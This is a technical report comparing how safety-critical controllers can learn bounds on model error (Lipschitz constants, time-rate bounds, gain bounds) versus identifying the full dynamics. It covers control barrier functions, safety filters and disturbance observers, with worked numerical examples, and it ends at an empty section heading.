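# Learning bounds on model-error rates versus full system identification for safe control

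## What does it mean to learn a bound on model error instead of the model?

A controller is a rule, usually implemented in software, that reads a machine's sensors and chooses its next input, such as a motor voltage or a steering angle. Engineers design controllers from a mathematical model of how the machine responds, and the model is always somewhat wrong, because tyres slip and payloads weigh more than specified. Safe control is the branch of control engineering concerned with keeping the machine out of dangerous states despite this error. One approach is to measure the machine in operation and learn what the model leaves out. Another is to learn only an upper limit on how fast the model's error can change as the machine moves or as time passes. The limit may be easier to obtain, since it is one number and the missing dynamics are a whole function, but whether it is, and what it can guarantee,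 depends on some definitions.

### The safety condition and the safety filter

Write x for the state, the list of numbers that describes the machine at a given moment (positions, speeds, temperatures), and u for the input. The true motion is then

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x, u).

The first two terms are the nominal model, the known but imperfect model the engineer uses to design the controller. The function f describes how the state drifts without input, and g describes how strongly each input affects it. The last term, d, is the model error, which is the difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model. The literature also calls it the residual or the unmodelled dynamics. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) splits d into a part that depends only on the state and a part that scales with the input. An unmodelled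 slope in the floor would belong to the first part, and a motor weaker than specified would belong to the second.

The engineer defines safety with a function h that is positive at acceptable states, zero at the edge of the danger zone and negative inside it. The safe set is the states where h(x) ≥ 0. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a safe system as one whose safe set is forward invariant. It traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that, for a smooth h whose slope does not vanish at the edge, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the edge.

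A test that applies only at the edge is awkward for a controller, which would have to act at the last instant. The modern version applies everywhere:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), with α a positive constant.

Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks towards zero near the edge. h can decay no faster than the exponential h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes the state outside, h becomes negative and the inequality forces it to rise, which moves the state back towards the safe set. A control barrier function is an h for which, at every state, at least one available input satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues allow a more general increasing function of h on the right-hand side, while *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the plain multiple αh, which is enough here.

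For example, suppose a trolley rolls along a line towards a wall at x = 10 metres, and the input u is its commanded speed. The nominal model is dx/dt = u, the barrier function is h = 10 − x, and α is 1 per second. The condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x, so at 8 metres the trolley may move at up to 2 metres per second.

The usual way to enforce the condition is a safety filter, a layer between an existing controller and the machine. *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem* (2023) describes it as a controller that modifies another one, preferably as little as possible, so that the resulting system is safe. At each step, the filter picks the input closest to the one the existing controller proposed, among all inputs that satisfy the barrier condition. The condition is linear in u and the distance is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve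 quickly. If the trolley's controller proposes 3 metres per second at the 8-metre mark, the filter sends 2 instead, but it would leave a proposal of 1 unchanged.

Now suppose the floor slopes towards the wall and adds half a metre per second to the trolley's speed. The filter still sends 2, but the trolley moves at 2.5 and the condition fails. In general, the true rate of change of h is the rate the nominal model predicts plus the slope of h multiplied by d. Taylor and colleagues point out that when this second term is unknown, it is impossible to verify whether a given input satisfies the condition. The filter therefore needs a computable substitute for that term.

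### Two things to learn

The direct approach is to learn d through system identification, which means estimating the dynamics themselves, as parameters or as a function, from measured data. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) does this by subtracting the nominal model's prediction from each observed next state and fitting the differences with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a best guess of d and a standard deviation for any state and input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from them. The controller plans with the best guess and keeps a safety margin of some multiple of the standard deviation, chosen so that the true error lies within the margin with a stated probability.

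The alternative is to learn a rate bound, an upper limit on how fast d changes. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) estimate such a bound from stored data and use it to design a controller. They argue that the unknown component itself may not need modelling. For the trolley, identification would map the floor's effect at every position, while a rate bound would be a single limit, such as a change in the effect of at most 0.1 metres per second for each metre travelled.

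The two approaches overlap, because a method that learns the error function d also starts from an assumed bound on its regularity. Koller and colleagues can trust their margins only because they assume a limit on the complexity of d (technically, on its norm in a space of functions tied to the Gaussian process), which implies that d cannot change arbitrarily fast. Such a method then uses data to estimate d, while a bound-learning method uses data to estimate the bound.

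### Three forms of the bound

The state-based form is a Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest number L for which

‖d(x, u) − d(x′, u′)‖ ≤ L‖(x, u) − (x′, u′)‖

for every two pairs of state and input, where ‖·‖ measures length. In words, the error never changes by more than L times the change in its argument. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the example of 1.5 sin(q), whose steepest slope, at q = 0, is 1.5. The function also happens never to exceed 1.5 in size, which invites confusion between the two quantities. Speed up the wave to 1.5 sin(10q) and the size is unchanged, but the Lipschitz constant becomes 15.

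The time-based form is a limit ω on how fast the error changes: ‖dd/dt‖ ≤ ω. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) assumes this limit for a slowly varying disturbance. When d depends only on the state, a Lipschitz constant yields a time-based bound. If the error changes by at most 0.1 per metre and the trolley never exceeds 2.5 metres per second, the error changes by at most 0.25 per second. A time-based bound does not always yield a Lipschitz constant, because a disturbance such as a gust of wind varies with time and may have no fixed relation to the state. If d also depends on the input, a jump in the input can make d jump, so no finite ω exists unless the controller also limits how fast its input changes.

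The third form comes from linear systems, where the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) write such a plant (the machine under control) as a modelled part W plus an unmodelled part Δ, which represents faster dynamics that the engineer knows poorly or has left out on purpose. An example would be the flexing of a robot arm that the model treats as rigid. Given an input signal v, Δ produces an output signal Δv. The size of a signal, written ‖v‖, is the square root of its energy, and its energy is its square added up over time. The gain of Δ, or H-infinity norm, is the largest ratio γ of output size to input size that any input can produce, so ‖Δv‖ ≤ γ‖v‖.

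Gain bounds size, not rate. Nothing in that inequality compares the outputs for two different inputs. For a linear Δ, however, the difference between two outputs is the output for the difference, Δv − Δv′ = Δ(v − v′), and applying the gain to the right-hand side gives

‖Δv − Δv′‖ ≤ γ‖v − v′‖.

This is the Lipschitz inequality again, with whole signals in place of states. The two bounds are the same for linear systems but can differ when the error is nonlinear. For example, v sin(10v) never exceeds v in magnitude, but its slope is unbounded as v grows. The "rate" here is the change in output per change in input signal, so the output can still change quickly in time even if the gain is small.

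A bound on model error is easy to confuse with a bound on how well the finished system performs. *Learning-Enabled Robust Control with Noisy Measurements* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2022) gives the second kind by bounding the gain from disturbances to errors for the whole closed loop (machine, controller and learning procedure together).

### Why a rate bound needs an anchor

Suppose one floor adds a constant 0.3 metres per second to the trolley's velocity and another adds a constant 5. On both floors, d has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The trolley needs a slightly lower speed limit on the first floor, but on the second it hits the wall unless it drives hard in reverse. A rate bound alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it limits how fast d varies but does not limit its level. The level must be fixed by something else, which this report calls an anchor.

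The simplest starting point is a value of d measured nearby. Suppose that at 7 metres the trolley receives a command of 1 metre per second but moves at 1.3, so the error there is 0.3. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per metre, the error at 8 metres lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and a filter that guards against an error of 0.4 caps the command at 1.6. The interval widens as the trolley moves further from its last measurement.

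An equilibrium can take the place of a measurement. Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the unmodelled term φ satisfies φ(0) = 0 at the origin, where the machine rests. The Lipschitz inequality then gives ‖φ(q)‖ ≤ L‖q‖, which bounds the size of φ. The bound is tight near the resting point and gets looser with distance.

A controller can also update its anchor as it moves by using a disturbance observer, which estimates the current value of d online from the difference between the motion the nominal model predicts and the measured motion. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, combine an observer with a fixed anchor. They assume a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the size of d at the origin, which together bound the size of d over the whole operating region. The filter has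 only this crude bound during the first sampling interval. After that, it has the observer's estimate, whose error bound shrinks towards zero as the sampling interval shrinks, as far as the hardware and measurement noise allow.

The 2024 observer paper shows that, with only a limit ω on dd/dt, an observer's estimate converges exponentially to within a bounded error. However, ω does not limit the initial error, which matters during start-up. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) addresses this by assuming two constants, one that bounds the size of the disturbance and one that bounds its derivative.

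Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) prove in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* that some such information is necessary. When f is entirely unknown, no controller that sees only the present state can guarantee that the system never leaves the safe set, even if it knows g exactly. A controller that also sees any stretch of recent history, however short, can guarantee this if it knows roughly how inputs act on the state. It can subtract the known effect of the last input from the velocity a moment ago to find the unknown drift at the current position. Their theorem is for continuous time, where this measurement of the drift is always up to date. A controller that samples at intervals also needs to limit how much the drift can change between samples, and a rate bound provides that limit.

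The size of the model error d mostly doesn't matter when the question is whether two trajectories of the same machine converge on each other. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) treats this case. Bounding the size of the error separately on each trajectory leaves a constant offset, whereas bounding the difference between the two errors by L‖x − x′‖ leaves none, because that bound vanishes as the trajectories meet. The proof still uses a limit on the error's size in one of its terms.

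### Assumed bounds and learned bounds

The bound is often an assumption. An engineer who knows the steepest ramp in the warehouse, or the strongest gust in which the drone will fly, can write down a bound before collecting any data. Cheng and colleagues take both of their constants as known. Sample complexity, the number of measurements needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, does not apply to an assumed bound. Comparing the data needed to learn a bound with the data needed to identify the system therefore only makes sense when the bound must also come from data.

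Chakrabarty and colleagues treat the Lipschitz constant as unknown. Any two data points give a slope, the change in the error divided by the distance between the points, and with exact data no such slope can exceed the true constant. The observed slopes therefore underestimate the constant, and an underestimate is unsafe. Their method has to extrapolate from these slopes to the largest possible one. It also assumes that the data cover a region where the error is steepest, which for 1.5 sin(q) means samples on both sides of zero.

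An assumed bound can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a robust guarantee covers only the uncertainty that the analysis has identified and bounded. Cheng and colleagues found their error bound quite loose in most cases, and expect it to hold in practice even if the assumed constants are somewhat too small. They also suggest simulating a few candidate error functions and using the tighter bound that results. This is a reasonable engineering shortcut, but the tighter bound isn't based on physics or on data from the machine, and the proof no longer covers it.

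### From assumed bounds to fitted models

The choice between bounding an error and learning it is older than machine learning. Robust control takes the bound as given. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes how the engineer specifies a set of possible disturbances and unknown dynamics, finds one controller that works for all of them, and leaves it unchanged afterwards. The resulting controller is conservative, meaning that it loses performance or operating range by guarding against errors that do not occur. For example, the trolley moves slowly on level ground if its controller assumes a downhill slope everywhere.

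Adaptive control, which Annaswamy and Fradkov trace to 1950s autopilots for high-performance aircraft, instead assumes the form of the dynamics is known and estimates a few unknown parameters during operation. Learning here means estimating those parameters accurately, which requires persistent excitation, meaning inputs that vary enough for the data to reveal every unknown parameter. An aircraft flying straight and level, for example, generates little information about how it turns. By the early 1980s researchers had found that the standard adaptation rules could fail under bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, and some of the repairs used bounds, such as confining the estimates to a plausible range. The *Physical AI* survey points out that guarantees proved for constant parameters do not carry over unchanged to drifting ones, for which a bound on the rate of drift gives a bounded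 error rather than exact convergence.

Neural networks entered control research in the early 1990s, but fitting the unknown dynamics d with flexible models became a large field in the 2010s. Brunke and colleagues, writing in 2021, count a rise from tens of publications on safe learning to over a thousand within a few years. Most of the work they describe fits d with Gaussian processes or neural networks. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) still learns d, but fits its state-dependent and input-dependent parts separately. Brunke and colleagues also list another way to use data to improve robust control, which is to learn a smaller uncertainty set without identifying the dynamics inside it.

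## How can a controller stay safe knowing only how fast the error varies with the state?

A Lipschitz constant L is useful only if the error is known at some state. If the error is zero where the machine rests, an engineer can use L to choose a single controller in advance that works for every error the bound allows. If the machine measures its error as it runs, a safety filter can use L to bound the error at states near each measurement. Designing in advance reduces all the data to L, while the filter keeps its measurements and builds up a model of the error as they accumulate.

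### One controller for every error within the bound

Chakrabarty and colleagues design in advance. They work in discrete time, where the state x becomes x⁺ one time step later:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Gφ(Cx).

In the nominal model, the matrix A gives the effect of the present state and B gives the effect of the input. The model error is Gφ(Cx). The unmodelled part, φ, depends on some combination of states q = Cx, and G determines which states it affects.

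The method requires knowing A, B and the positions of the non-zero entries of G in advance. It also assumes that φ(0) = 0 and that φ has a finite Lipschitz constant everywhere. It does not need the exact entries of C, because L can absorb any scaling in C and a statistical procedure identifies which states φ depends on from stored data.

The controller is linear feedback, u = Kx, and the task is to choose the gain matrix K. The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. If V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so that V(x⁺) ≤ ρ²V(x) for some ρ below 1, the state converges exponentially to the origin.

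Substituting the dynamics turns V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) into a quadratic expression in x and φ. It contains the square of φ with a positive sign, so a large enough φ would violate the condition. The bound ‖φ(q)‖ ≤ L‖q‖ rules this out. In squared form it is

L²‖q‖² − ‖φ‖² ≥ 0.

The design adds this non-negative quantity to the Lyapunov condition, multiplied by a positive weight w, and requires that

V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) + w(L²‖q‖² − ‖φ‖²) ≤ 0

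for every x and every φ, treated as unrelated vectors. For the true error the added term is non-negative, so the remaining terms must be zero or negative, which is the decrease in V that the proof needs. The only fact about φ in this inequality is L.

The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + φ(x) with L = 0.3 illustrates the condition. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step even if φ is zero. Choosing u = −1.2x cancels the known part and leaves x⁺ = φ(x), which is at most 0.3 times the size of x, so ρ = 0.3. A weaker gain, u = −0.7x, leaves 0.5x + φ(x) and guarantees only ρ = 0.8. If L were 1 or more, the bound would allow both φ(x) = x and φ(x) = −x, and no single linear gain stabilises both.

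This is also why underestimating L is worse than overestimating it. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that a gain designed for too large an L also works for the true L. A gain designed for too small an L has no such guarantee. However, a gross overestimate can leave the design problem with no solution.

With many states, the inequality becomes the condition that a matrix built from P, K, w and L has no positive eigenvalues. This matrix contains products of P and K, which make a direct search hard. Substituting S = P⁻¹ and Y = KS makes the condition linear in the unknowns. Semidefinite programming, a standard technique for optimising over matrices under such conditions, can then find a solution efficiently if one exists, and the gain is K = YS⁻¹.

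A second matrix condition ensures that the input Kx respects its limit, such as |u| ≤ 1, everywhere inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. Because V never increases, a state that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, so the input stays within its limit. The theorem doesn't cover limits on the state, but an engineer can ensure that such a state also stays safe by checking that the ellipsoid fits inside the safe set.

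The proof compares φ(q) only with φ(0), so it needs only a bound on the ratio ‖φ(q)‖/‖q‖, not the full Lipschitz constant. Using the Lipschitz constant therefore makes the design more conservative than necessary when the error oscillates quickly with the state but stays small relative to it.

### The pendulum test

The main numerical example is a simulated pendulum driven by a torque. The design treats the pull of gravity, which varies with the sine of the angle, as unknown. The true Lipschitz constant of this term is 11.04, and the estimate from 50 stored measurements is 11.51.

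A reinforcement learning procedure starts from the semidefinite design and improves the controller during operation. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared four starting points: two from the semidefinite design, with L set to 11.14 and 12.29, one from a standard linear design that ignored gravity, and one chosen at random. All four brought the pendulum to rest. The two Lipschitz designs did best on a combined measure of distance from rest and control effort, and the looser estimate did only slightly worse than the tighter one. The design that ignored gravity did worst.

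In this comparison, the bound improved performance but wasn't necessary for stability. It mattered more in a separate test with a different learning procedure. There, a random start made the state diverge at first, while the Lipschitz design converged from every starting state tried. The controller also kept the input within a limit of |u| ≤ 1 from 20 random starting states inside the ellipsoid.

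A larger example had 20 states and ten inputs. The true matrix A was unstable and unknown, and the design used a different matrix, A₀. The model error, (A − A₀)x, had 400 unknown coefficients, but the design used only a bound on its Lipschitz constant. The estimated bound was 0.43, and the true constant was 0.34. The controller stabilised the system from all 100 random starting states. Both examples are simulations without measurement noise, so they test the method's logic more than its robustness on hardware.

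### Measurements as anchors

The gain K stays the same regardless of later measurements of the machine's error. A safety filter can instead use each measurement to bound the error at other states.

Suppose a system moves according to dx/dt = u + d(x) and must stay below x = 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 1, the barrier condition is

u + d(x) ≤ 1 − x.

The filter has the bound L = 2 and one measurement, d(0.5) = 0.3, obtained by subtracting the input from the observed velocity. The system is now at x = 0.7, 0.2 away from the measurement, so the error there is at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The barrier condition limits the total velocity to 0.3. The filter must therefore keep u at or below −0.4, which pushes the system backwards.

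If the true error is d(x) = 0.6x, its value at 0.7 is only 0.42, and u could be as high as −0.12. A second measurement nearby recovers most of the difference. At x = 0.72 the measured error is 0.432, so the error at 0.7 is at most 0.432 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.472.

| Information available to the filter | Largest possible error at x = 0.7 | Largest permitted u |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2 and a measurement at 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
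| L = 2 and measurements at 0.5 and 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| The true error function | 0.42 | −0.12 |

The missing information also limits how far the system can go. With only the measurement at 0.5, the largest input the filter permits beyond that point is 1.7 − 3x. Under the true error this gives a velocity of 1.7 − 2.4x, which falls to zero at about x = 0.71, so the system stops there. With full knowledge of d, it could get arbitrarily close to 1. If it takes a new measurement where it stops, the stopping point moves to 0.83, and another measurement there moves it to 0.90. Each new measurement removes about 42% of the remaining distance to 1. A controller can therefore start with very little data and extend its range without leaving the safe set, provided L is correct.

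### How stored measurements become a model

With many measurements, each one gives an upper and a lower limit on the error at the current state, and the filter can keep the tightest of each:

upper(x) = the smallest value of d(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ over all measurements i,

lower(x) = the largest value of d(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖ over all measurements i.

These two functions are envelopes because the true error must lie between them everywhere. The nearest measurement usually gives the tightest limits, but a more distant one with a lower error can give a tighter upper limit. In the example with two measurements, the envelopes at x = 0.7 are 0.392 and 0.472.

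The midpoint between the envelopes gives a prediction of the error. At x = 0.7 it is 0.432, and the true value is 0.42. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) analyse this predictor in *Lipschitz Interpolation*. The method is also called non-linear set membership, because the envelopes describe the set of all functions that agree with the data and the bound. Huang and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Milanese and Novara that the envelopes are the exact limits of that set, so no method can get tighter limits from the same data without assuming more about d. If each measurement may be wrong by up to e, both envelopes move outwards by e.

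As measurements fill a region, the envelopes close in on the true error. Without noise, if every state lies within a distance r of some measurement, the gap between them is at most 2Lr. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for randomly placed measurements with bounded noise. When the noise is, for example, uniformly distributed between its limits, the largest prediction error over the region shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

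(log N / N)^(1/(m+1)),

where N is the number of measurements and m is the number of variables that the error depends on. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes 2^(m+1) times as many measurements, which is 8 times as many for two variables and 128 times as many for six. The envelopes converge at the same rate. The result holds for any L at or above the true constant, so an overestimate makes the envelopes wider but they still converge.

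Huang and colleagues compare this with the best known rate for Gaussian process regression under standard noise assumptions, where the exponent is 1/(m+2). Lipschitz interpolation converges faster when the noise often comes close to its limits and more slowly when it rarely does, because the envelopes depend on the most extreme noise values, whereas Gaussian processes average out the noise.

A filter that stores its measurements is therefore doing system identification. It starts with a bound and almost no knowledge of d, and ends with an estimate of d with known limits on its accuracy. The pendulum design does not estimate d, because more data can only improve its estimate of L. Even with the exact value of L, its gain must work for every function with the same bound.

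The filter only needs to know d accurately at the states the system is about to visit, though, so another result from Huang and colleagues is more relevant to control. They study a system that learns from its own trajectory, with bounded inputs and bounded dynamics, and prove that the expected prediction error at the next state it visits tends to zero, even if the trajectory never reaches most of the state space.

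This method depends on L being large enough, and measurements can sometimes show that it isn't. For example, a noise-free reading of 0.9 at x = 0.72 would imply a slope of about 2.7 from the first measurement, more than L allows, and the upper envelope would fall below the lower one. But L may be too small even if the envelopes never cross, since the steepest part of the error may lie between two measurements.

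### When the effect of the input is also unknown

The scalar example assumed that the input acts on the velocity exactly as the nominal model predicts, so one subtraction gives d. Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu (2021), in *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers*, drop this assumption. They have in mind a machine that has had an abrupt failure, after which the old model is useless and the only data come from the current run. The controller does not know the drift f or the input effect g, only upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants.

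One measurement gives only the sum f + gu, which isn't enough to determine f and g separately. The algorithm therefore keeps an interval of possible values for each. At a new measurement, it widens the earlier intervals by L times the distance travelled, then removes any values that contradict the observed motion. It goes through all the measurements repeatedly until the intervals stop shrinking.

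Suppose the input is zero at the first measurement and the observed rate of change is 0.3, so f is 0.3 there. At a state 0.01 away, the input is 1 and the observed rate is 1.3. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 2, it has changed by at most 0.02 and lies between 0.28 and 0.32, so g is between 0.98 and 1.02. If the input had stayed at zero, the second measurement would have given no information about g. Knowing a Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't remove the need for varied inputs, which is a local version of persistent excitation.

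The controller then uses the estimate of g with a reciprocal barrier, a function that grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. The controller acts only near that edge. The computation needed to find the intervals grows with the square of the number of measurements, so the method would eventually have to discard some during a long run. Verginis and colleagues describe their assumptions as minor compared with related work, but the Lipschitz bounds have to hold for the machine after its failure, when an engineer knows least about it.

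### Finding the safe set from samples

A safety filter needs a valid barrier function h, and finding one is often the harder problem. A car five metres from a wall is in an acceptable position, but at high speed it can't stop in time. So the set that a controller can keep invariant is smaller than the set of acceptable states, and its shape depends on the dynamics.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, compute both the set and the barrier function from samples. Each sample records a state, an input and the state one step later. There is no nominal model, so L bounds the whole dynamics and not just the error. In two dimensions, the sampled states form the corners of a mesh of triangles, and h is a flat surface over each triangle. With h positive inside the safe set, as before, the condition at each corner is

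h(x⁺) ≥ γh(x) + bLc.

Here γ is a non-negative number chosen separately for each triangle, b is a limit on the slope of h, and c is at least the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, measured over state and input together. The last term is the safety margin. The next state from a point inside the triangle differs from the corresponding average of the corners' next states by at most Lc, so h changes by at most bLc between them. If the corners satisfy the condition with this margin, every point in the triangle satisfies it without the margin. An optimisation procedure searches for a surface h that meets the condition at every corner, then enlarges the safe set as far as it can.

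The number of samples depends heavily on L. A linear test system with L = 0.58 needed a grid of 441 samples. For a nonlinear system with L = 4.05, the grid had 10,201 samples, and the margin bLc was still about twice as large for the same slope b. Adding a control input to the linear system meant testing 21 inputs at each of the 441 states. The safe set for the nonlinear system was larger than one from a model-based calculation with a simple Lyapunov function, and the safe set for the linear system with an input came close to the largest possible.

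The margin also rules out some sets that are safe. Every state on the edge must move strictly inwards within one step, so the method can't certify a set in which states travel along the edge. The number of samples also grows quickly with dimension. The linear example used 21 grid points per axis, and the same spacing in six dimensions would need about 86 million samples. Strong and colleagues can add samples only where the mesh needs refining, which should help, but in their two-dimensional test this took 453 samples, slightly more than the uniform grid.

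They assume that L is known but not necessarily tight. In the linear example, though, they use the exact norm of the true system matrix, which someone without a model wouldn't know. A looser constant would require a proportionally finer grid to keep the same margin. This is a practical reason to use a nominal model in the other methods, because subtracting a good one usually leaves an error with a smaller Lipschitz constant than the full dynamics.

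A filter can also extrapolate control actions. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) use model predictive control, which plans ahead by repeated optimisation, to calculate safe input limits during training. In operation, a filter relies on Lipschitz continuity to interpolate between actions already certified as safe, which avoids solving an optimisation problem in real time. They test the approach on a simulated flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. The guarantee covers only states near the training data, and distance restricts the envelopes in the same way.

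### Using the bound to find reachable states

In *Reachable Predictive Control*, Shafa, Meng and Ornik (2026) also consider a machine whose dynamics have just changed. Their controller has no nominal model or earlier data. It uses Lipschitz bounds to work out which states it can certainly reach, so that it doesn't head for a target it can't reach and hit an obstacle on the way.

The controller adds small variations to its input and observes the response to learn the drift and the input's effect at the current state. It then computes the guaranteed reachable set, which contains the states that every system consistent with this local information and the Lipschitz bounds could reach in the available time. It steers to a point in that set and repeats these steps.

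The calculation replaces the unknown system with a simpler, weaker one. If the drift is zero at the starting state, the guaranteed speed at a distance r from it is b − cr, where b is the smallest effect a full-strength input can have at the start and c is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the drift and the input effect. With b = 1 and c = 3, the values in one of the simulations, the guaranteed speed falls to zero a third of a unit from the start. In 0.1 seconds the system can certainly move 0.086 units, compared with 0.1 if the input kept its full effect. The bound is only slightly conservative over such a short distance, which is why the controller keeps stopping to measure again.

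Shafa and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle crossing dirt, gravel and grass. It had to keep its speed between 2.2 and 2.8 metres per second and follow a path around obstacles at known positions. It avoided every obstacle and stayed within the speed limits. Each round of calculation took about 0.081 seconds and the planning period was 0.1 seconds, so the method was just fast enough to run in real time. The vehicle chose among reachable targets by predicting five periods ahead, assuming that the local dynamics stayed the same. This longer prediction was an approximation and had no guarantee.

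The simulation set the Lipschitz constant of the drift to zero and that of the input effect to 3 throughout. Zero is reasonable while the vehicle stays on one surface, where rolling resistance is constant. But the resistance jumps at the boundary between gravel and grass, and no finite Lipschitz constant can bound a jump. The vehicle probably handled the jump because it measured its dynamics again within a fraction of a second, but the proof doesn't cover the moment of crossing.

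## How can a controller stay safe knowing only how fast the error varies with time?

A filter built on a disturbance observer needs a bound on how fast the error varies with time, ‖dd/dt‖ ≤ ω, and a limit on how wrong the first estimate can be. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, because the observer re-estimates the error continuously and stores no earlier values.

### How the observer tracks the error

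Take the system dx/dt = u + d again. The controller knows u and measures x. It could estimate d by subtracting u from the velocity, but a velocity computed from successive position readings is very noisy. The observer avoids this step by keeping one extra number, z, and calculating

d̂ = lx − z, with dz/dt = l(u + d̂).

Here d̂ is the estimate of d, and l is the observer gain, a positive constant that the engineer chooses (unrelated to the Lipschitz constant L). The term lx follows the measured motion, while z follows the motion that the nominal model and the current estimate predict. The estimate changes only when the two differ. Differentiating it gives

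dd̂/dt = l(u + d) − l(u + d̂) = l(d − d̂).

The input cancels, and the estimate moves towards the true error at a speed proportional to the gap between them. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, points out that the input cancels only if the observer receives the input the machine applied, after any change by the safety filter.

Write e = d − d̂ for the estimation error. Then

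de/dt = dd/dt − le.

The second term pulls e towards zero, and the first pushes it away with a strength of at most ω. The two balance when e reaches ω/l, and solving the equation gives

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|exp(−lt) + (ω/l)(1 − exp(−lt)).

*Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) proves this bound, including for errors that change direction too sharply to have a derivative at every instant. Intuitively, the estimate lags the truth by about 1/l seconds, and in that time the error can change by up to ω/l. With ω = 0.5 and l = 10, the bound settles at 0.05. If the first estimate is wrong by 1, the bound falls to about 0.10 after 0.3 seconds and 0.06 after 0.5 seconds.

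### From the estimate to a safe input

The system must again stay below x = 1, so with h = 1 − x and α = 1 the barrier condition is u + d ≤ 1 − x. Once the observer has settled, d is at most d̂ + 0.05, and the filter enforces

u ≤ 1 − x − d̂ − 0.05.

At x = 0.7, where the true error is 0.42, an exact estimate gives a limit of −0.17. The Lipschitz filter needed two stored measurements to reach the same limit. If the error d depends only on x, it stops changing as the system slows down, so the estimate becomes exact and the system comes to rest at x = 0.95. With the Lipschitz filter and one stored measurement, the system stopped at x = 0.71.

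However, the margin of 0.05 never shrinks. Stored measurements keep narrowing the envelopes around d, but the observer has to estimate the error again each time the system returns to the same place, and it gives no information about the error anywhere else.

The start-up period needs separate treatment, because the first estimate may be wrong by much more than 0.05. Alan and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to use the larger of the initial error and ω/l as a permanent margin, which is safe from any starting point in the safe set. The other keeps the small margin but requires the system to start far enough inside:

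h(0) ≥ (|e(0)| − ω/l)/(l − α), with l greater than α.

The observer then converges before the system can reach the edge. In the scalar example, if the initial error is 1, the system must start at or below x = 0.89.

The test case is a simulated truck following a car at 20 metres per second over hills, where the unknown road grade affects the truck's acceleration. The barrier function h is the gap between them minus a minimum gap that grows with speed. With the parameters used, the permanent margin keeps the truck about 40 metres further back than the minimum gap requires, compared with about 4 metres for the small margin. The small margin failed when the truck started at the minimum gap but was safe when it started with about 11 metres to spare. The initial error in these runs was nearly three times the largest effect the hills could have, so an observer that started from zero would have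 had a smaller initial error.

Another design, from Daş and Murray (2022) in *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, subtracts a margin that shrinks over time with the bound on the estimation error. In a simulated cruise-control task, a filter without an observer let the car get too close to the one ahead. A filter with a fixed allowance for disturbances was safe but tracked the target speed poorly, while the observer-based filter was safe and tracked it well. Daş and Murray calculated the rate bound from the same disturbance they simulated, so the test doesn't show what happens if the bound is wrong.

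*Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* instead includes the estimation error e in the barrier, as βh − e²/2 with a positive constant β. Keeping this quantity non-negative keeps h non-negative, and the protected set expands towards the full safe set as the observer converges. On a simulated two-joint robot arm, this filter followed the desired angles much more closely than one that always allowed for the largest possible disturbance. If ω is not exactly known, a modified version gives a weaker guarantee called input-to-state safety, which lets the state leave the safe set by a limited amount.

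A similar construction in *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* requires no limit on the disturbance's size. It also uses the disturbance estimate to move the edge of the safe set. In the cruise-control example, the required gap grows when the observer detects a descent, because a car needs more room to brake downhill. The observer is designed as if the road grade were constant, which is reasonable for gentle hills but ignores the rate limit that the theorem depends on.

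A disturbance is harder to handle when it affects safety before the control input can. In the missile example from the 2022 paper, a disturbance changes the angle of attack directly, whereas a command must first move the tail fin. One solution there is an extended observer that also estimates the disturbance's derivatives. It tracked better than the other method tried, but it also requires limits on those higher derivatives.

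### Why the observer gain cannot be very high

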